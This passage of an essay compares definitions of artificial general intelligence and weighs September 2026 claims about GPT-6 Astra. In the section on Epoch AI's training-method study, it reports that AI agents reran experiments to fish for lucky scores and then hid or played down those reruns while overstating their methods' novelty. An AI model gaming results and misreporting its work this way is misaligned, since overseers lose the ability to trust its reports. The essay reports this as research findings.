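Passing should therefore raise our confidence at least somewhat, unless every model would pass. By the same reasoning, the low scores ARC Prize reported in March were good evidence against AGI only if an AGI would have passed with the harness ARC Prize used. OpenAI's experiment in July gave reason to doubt this, because a system that learns very well could still fail if the harness keeps deleting its reasoning.

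ARC Prize also says its tests will keep changing. It uses them to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, so it makes a new test whenever models close the gap that the last one measured. This is reasonable as long as the definition stays the same and each new test covers something the definition already includes.

ARC-AGI-4, the next version of the test, is planned for the first quarter of 2027. It will test what its designers call the "invention gap" by setting tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. ARC Prize required ordinary people to be able to solve its earlier tests without training. If it keeps this requirement, ARC-AGI-4 could measure a kind of everyday inventiveness that ARC Prize's definition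 of AGI already covers. If the new test instead requires discoveries that few people could make, a system could fail it and still be able to learn any skill an ordinary person can.

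## Which systems count as general under each definition

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as general depends on the definition, and the same is true of much more familiar systems. The table applies five definitions to nine systems. The tasks are those that human adults do at work and at home. To pass, a system must reach ordinary competence, and learners get about twenty years to do so. For skill-acquisition efficiency, experience counts from birth or from the start of training. Universal intelligence uses its own set of environments, and nobody can calculate its scores, so most of that column is guesswork.

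| System | Performance breadth | Universal intelligence | Learnable range | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning without built-in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program (Deep Blue) | Chess | Very low | Chess | Zero | None |
| AlphaZero, before training | None | Low | Three board games | Very low | None |
| Switchboard of narrow programs | Very wide | Low | Its list only | Zero | None |
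| AIXI | None at first | Highest possible | Almost unlimited | Probably very high | Almost unlimited |
| Honeybee | Almost none | Low | Almost none | Very low | Very little |
| Chimpanzee | A few everyday tasks | Unknown | Some everyday skills | Low | Some |
| Newborn child | None | Depends on when rewards come | Most human jobs | High | Wide |
| Educated adult | A job or two and everyday life | Unknown | Most human jobs | High | Wide |
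| Frontier AI model, late 2026 | Wide for computer work, almost none for physical work | Unknown | Disputed | Low, or high if pretraining is free | Disputed |

The chess program is narrow under every definition, and the honeybee is only slightly more general. Bees quickly learn which flowers have nectar and where they grow, but this helps them very little on a list of human tasks. The bee would look fairly versatile on a list of insect tasks, most of which a human adult would fail.

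AlphaZero's learnable range depends on whether experience is measured in time or in games. It trained on chess for nine hours, well within the twenty-year limit. But it would probably still play badly after as many games as a person could play in twenty years. It gets no credit in the last column because programmers supplied the rules of every game it learned. MuZero would get credit for the same games because it learned them without being given the rules.

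The breadth and learning definitions classify the switchboard and AIXI in nearly opposite ways. The switchboard can do a great deal on its first day but never learns anything else. AIXI starts out incompetent at every human job, unless someone picks a reference machine that favours one, but it could learn almost any of them because it has unlimited computation. Wang's definition excludes both, the switchboard because it doesn't adapt and AIXI because its resources are unlimited.

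Chimpanzees are a good reason to treat generality as a matter of degree. A yes-or-no definition set at the human level classes them with bees as not general, yet captive chimpanzees have learned to touch numerals on a screen in the right order, a task their ancestors never faced.

### The newborn child

A newborn can cry, suck and grasp a finger, but can't do any task on the list. A pocket calculator has more performance breadth.

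Someone who defines generality by performance can say that a newborn isn't generally intelligent yet. Ordinary usage gives this some support, since nobody expects a baby to do intellectual work. But a newborn chimpanzee also scores about zero, and if the two grow up in the same house, only the child will learn to read. The newborn child already differs from the chimpanzee in a way that a measure of current performance leaves out.

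Aristotle distinguished three senses in which someone can "know" grammar. They may be the kind of creature that can learn it, they may have learned it, or they may be using it at this moment. Definitions based on learning use "intelligent" in the first sense, in which even a newborn knows grammar, while definitions based on performance require a system to have already learned the skill.

If future abilities count, they should probably count only once learning has begun. By that rule, a fertilised egg isn't generally intelligent even though it can become a lawyer, because it grows but can't take in experience. A newborn is already learning from what it sees and hears. The boundary isn't sharp, because a child's brain keeps growing for years while the child learns.

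An untrained neural network, together with its training program, is harder to classify. It can't do anything at first, but with enough text it can learn law, French and Python. If we call a newborn general because of what it could learn, it seems we should say the same of the network, at least for work done in text. With no limit on experience, the network could be about as general as a baby. A limit separates them, because the BabyLM models, given only about as many words as a child encounters, fell well short of people at understanding language.

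The time limit also affects how the newborn compares with an adult. The adult can learn many jobs in one year and the newborn none, but over twenty years the newborn may be able to learn a slightly wider range of skills. For example, few people who start learning a language at forty end up sounding like native speakers.

### The frontier model

A frontier model is in some ways the opposite of the newborn. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating ordinary software and 63.4% on questions from health professionals' work. It scored 0.84 out of 1 at transcribing printed string quartets, up from 0.19 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Few adults could do all of these even moderately well. But Astra can't fix a leak under a sink, so how broad it is depends heavily on whether the examiner counts physical work.

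People disagree about how well Astra learns partly because they count different things. Astra usually worked out ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. But it had already been trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and it does not retain what it learned about a game in the next session unless software saves its notes.

Another reason the last column of the table is hard to fill in is that the model's training text covers nearly every domain an examiner might choose. This problem doesn't arise for the newborn, because almost every human job is new to it.

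### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of Astra on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard took this as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, rather than a report that Astra had passed a test. According to Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), Brockman said in an interview recorded before the launch that OpenAI would cross most people's threshold for AGI with its previous model, Astra or the next one.

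It is unclear whether Brockman had a definition of AGI in mind. AGI Society found none in his statement, but The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the one in OpenAI's charter, "systems generally smarter than humans". The charter actually refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. What Brockman predicted depends on the definition. If AGI is whatever most people would accept as AGI, he was predicting public opinion, and a survey could test his prediction. If AGI means "generally smarter than humans", Astra would have to perform better than most people across a wide range of domains. Under the charter's wording, Astra would have to do most paid work better than people do, which is much harder to show.

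Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further on 6 September, writing that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition then, but he had accepted one in March. Keegan's *Jensen Huang* reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company, and Huang said he thought it already could. He meant a company worth a billion dollars, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he did not think an AI could run Nvidia.

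Fridman's question is about a single, very demanding task. A program that built one hugely popular app might pass and still be useless for anything else. TechSpot also reports that Huang told investors AGI was a senseless milestone that AI had already reached for certain tasks. That remark fits no definition of generality, since being good at certain tasks is what people normally mean by "narrow".

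The AI researcher Gary Marcus answered within hours, and Forrester quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, adds that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, since Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. This is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

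Marcus needs a definition of his own to say that AGI has not arrived. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bet about ten tasks, and according to AGI Society they regard success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. They mostly test breadth of performance at a very high level, with some testing of learning. Roytburg presents the list as making the "well-educated adult" definition tangible, but very few educated adults could write the screenplay, and the bet is older than the Hendrycks group's paper. On the day of the launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten.

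AGI Society compared Astra with many proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a creation that the machine's designers can't explain, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. It had no evidence that Astra could pass the coffee test. Most of the results it collected for Astra, such as 57.9% on Terminal-Bench and 41.4% on AutomationBench, measure performance rather than learning, with ARC-AGI-3 the main exception. The comparison therefore supports a claim about broad skill much better than a claim about learning.

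Two other sceptics applied different standards. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence for AGI, and ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, Goertzel's first point is hardly an objection, because a machine can match people without surpassing them. The lack of a creative spark matters more if general intelligence includes invention.

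### The case that AGI is already here

Well before Astra, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time already qualified as AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a language model trains on only one task, predicting the next word, but to predict all kinds of text well it has to acquire grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. People can then ask it for almost anything. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes the other tasks achievable. Models can also call on other programs where they are weak.

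Musser points out that language doesn't play this role in people. Some patients with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in the models. This seems a fair answer, because his claim is about what learning to predict text does to a neural network, and brains may work differently.

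A better objection is that users can ask a system for anything without getting a good answer. Agüera y Arcas treats the level of performance as a separate matter, and he is right that a system can be broad and mediocre. But if no minimum level is required, a program that answers every request with random words is also general. A test of generality therefore needs a pass level. The models of 2023 were already very broad by a low standard, but not by the standard of a competent professional. The essay's claim is therefore close to that of Morris's group, which classed the leading systems as general but only "emerging".

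The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made a similar case in *Nature* in 2026, arguing that a general intelligence need not be perfect or master every domain, since no human does. Goldfeder and colleagues cite both works as examples of confusion about the term, and object that language alone isn't enough for intelligence. Calling this confusion seems unfair, because a definition based on performance is coherent.

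The comparison with people has a weakness. We overlook a lawyer's ignorance of plumbing partly because she could learn it. If a model can't fill its gaps until its developer trains a new version, those gaps are more serious than the lawyer's, even if the model has fewer of them. Defenders can reply that a model that can take in a lot of text and keep good notes can fill some gaps while in use. Scores on existing tests don't show whether it can fill most of them, because that depends on the range of what it can learn.

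### Rediscovering a training method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a better way to train a language model after its pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It judged the agents' methods against a recent one by human researchers that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

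*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human method, known as SDPO. A model attempts a problem and gets feedback. The same model then uses the feedback to reassess each word it chose. Training shifts its original choices towards this better-informed assessment. This gives the model a correction at every word, while the more usual approach gives it only a weak signal about whether the whole answer succeeded.

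Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older methods. But Sol's method made training slower, and once Owen and Bye allowed for this and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their final write-ups, both agents hid or played down these reruns and exaggerated how new their methods were.

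This result is most relevant to Bennett's definition, in which an AGI must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. It is also somewhat relevant to the OpenAI charter, since research is valuable work. It has little bearing on performance breadth, because it concerns one task, and it isn't a clear test of learning a new domain, because the models already knew a lot about machine learning. An educated adult with no training in AI would have done worse than Sol, so the study isn't evidence that the models fall short of ordinary people.

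The comparison with researchers is also a harder test than it appears, because scientists publish the ideas that work, and SDPO had already succeeded when Epoch chose it. To find out whether people would do better, someone would have to give the same task and budget to researchers who hadn't read the paper.

Epoch's follow-up tests are in some ways stronger evidence against the models. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without crediting it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result. Implementing a method that someone else has described is ordinary professional work, so these failures count against a claim of broad professional competence.

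### The dispute without the word "general"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to tell whether people disagree only about a word. They stop using the word and try to state part of their disagreement without it. If they can, the dispute is at least partly about something else. Otherwise it is probably verbal, unless the word is too basic to replace with other words. In William James's famous example of a verbal dispute, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. Without the phrase "go round", everyone agrees that he passes north, east, south and west of the squirrel and never gets behind it.

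The disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach is much like the argument about the squirrel, because it depends on what "general" means. Put without that word, Agüera y Arcas's claim is that people can ask language models to do an open-ended range of things, and Bach's is that the models needed vastly more text than a person and use a lot of computing power. Each could accept the other's claim. They may still disagree about goals, specifically what researchers should build next.

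Marcus disagrees with Brockman and Huang about what Astra can do as well as about definitions. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where a program can check the answer. Anyone who thinks Astra can already do most paid work must disagree. Huang's position in March also implies that an AI could build a billion-dollar business. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, says this will remain hypothetical until somebody sees it happen.

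In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on paid work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One research group's work is a small sample of the economy, but it is well suited to AI because people do most of it on a computer.

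The choice of definition matters less if broad performance predicts fast learning in a new domain, because the same systems will then tend to do well under both. People with high scores on broad mental tests do tend to learn new jobs faster. That link may not hold for models, because people acquire nearly all their skills by learning, over similar lengths of time, while a developer can add skills to a model by supplying more data.

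OpenAI's launch page gives scores for three models on both ARC-AGI-3 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Combined index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 30.2% |

Sol and Astra have almost the same index score, but their results on the unfamiliar games are very far apart. Opus 5 has the highest index score but finished far behind Astra on the games. Part of the gap comes from the software that preserved Astra's reasoning, though Astra still scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. A combined score can therefore be a very poor predictor of how quickly similar models will learn a new game.

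Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and the index may not measure breadth well. Astra scored much higher than Sol on several other tests, including one of scientific computing (64.6% against 22.4%) and AutomationBench (41.4% against 18.1%). They scored nearly the same on a life science test. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but these results suggest that Astra's improvement was fairly broad and that the index missed much of it.

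Scores on broad tests and on ARC have both risen enormously, so a chart of every model since 2023 would show a strong correlation between them. This wouldn't settle the question, because newer models have better training of every kind. A better study would compare models released within a few months of each other, on a domain that none of their developers had prepared them for.

Even the purely verbal part of the dispute matters when a contract or law depends on whether AGI exists, because the definition then determines who gets paid or what a company must do. Goldfeder's group also argues that what a field calls its goal affects what people try to build.

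### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Someone forecasting effects on jobs should start with performance breadth, with tasks weighted by what employers pay for them and a pass level that an employer would accept, because employers care mostly about the quality of the work and little about how the machine learned to do it. This definition misleads when people measure it with ordinary benchmarks. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and compare new models with old ones more than with people, and that developers sometimes train models for the test.

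Average scores also don't include the time people spend supervising a system. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 moved his old playlists to a new music service, but only after he had "babysat" it for three hours. A system that completes two thirds of every task may not replace anybody if a person has to find and finish the other third.

Halperin would look for AGI in financial markets instead. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10%, real rates would be far higher than they are. He cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a point on average around major AI releases. Interest rates are useful evidence about what investors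 expect but weak evidence about any system's generality, because a very capable machine would barely affect growth if businesses were slow to adopt it.

A measure of learning is better for predicting how a system will cope with unfamiliar situations, but Chollet's formula needs a change because it reduces a system's score for relevant knowledge the system already has. A manager who needs solar panels installed next week should want the worker to have such knowledge, so she needs the early part of each candidate's learning curve, from the day the job starts. The full formula is more useful to a researcher deciding which learning method to develop, because it helps to separate the effect of a good method from that of a large supply of data. Either measure can mislead if the test is much tidier than the situations that matter. For example, a high score on games with fixed rules is weak evidence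 that a system can deal with customers who change their minds.

Learnable range is useful for longer-term decisions. A school cares about what its pupils could learn over years, and a regulator might care whether a few weeks of extra training would give a harmless model a dangerous skill. A test of current performance would measure neither. But learnable range is misleading without a limit on time and data.

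Universal intelligence is most useful for proving results about ideal agents, such as what an agent could achieve with unlimited computation. It would be a poor guide for choosing between two real systems because nobody can calculate their scores.
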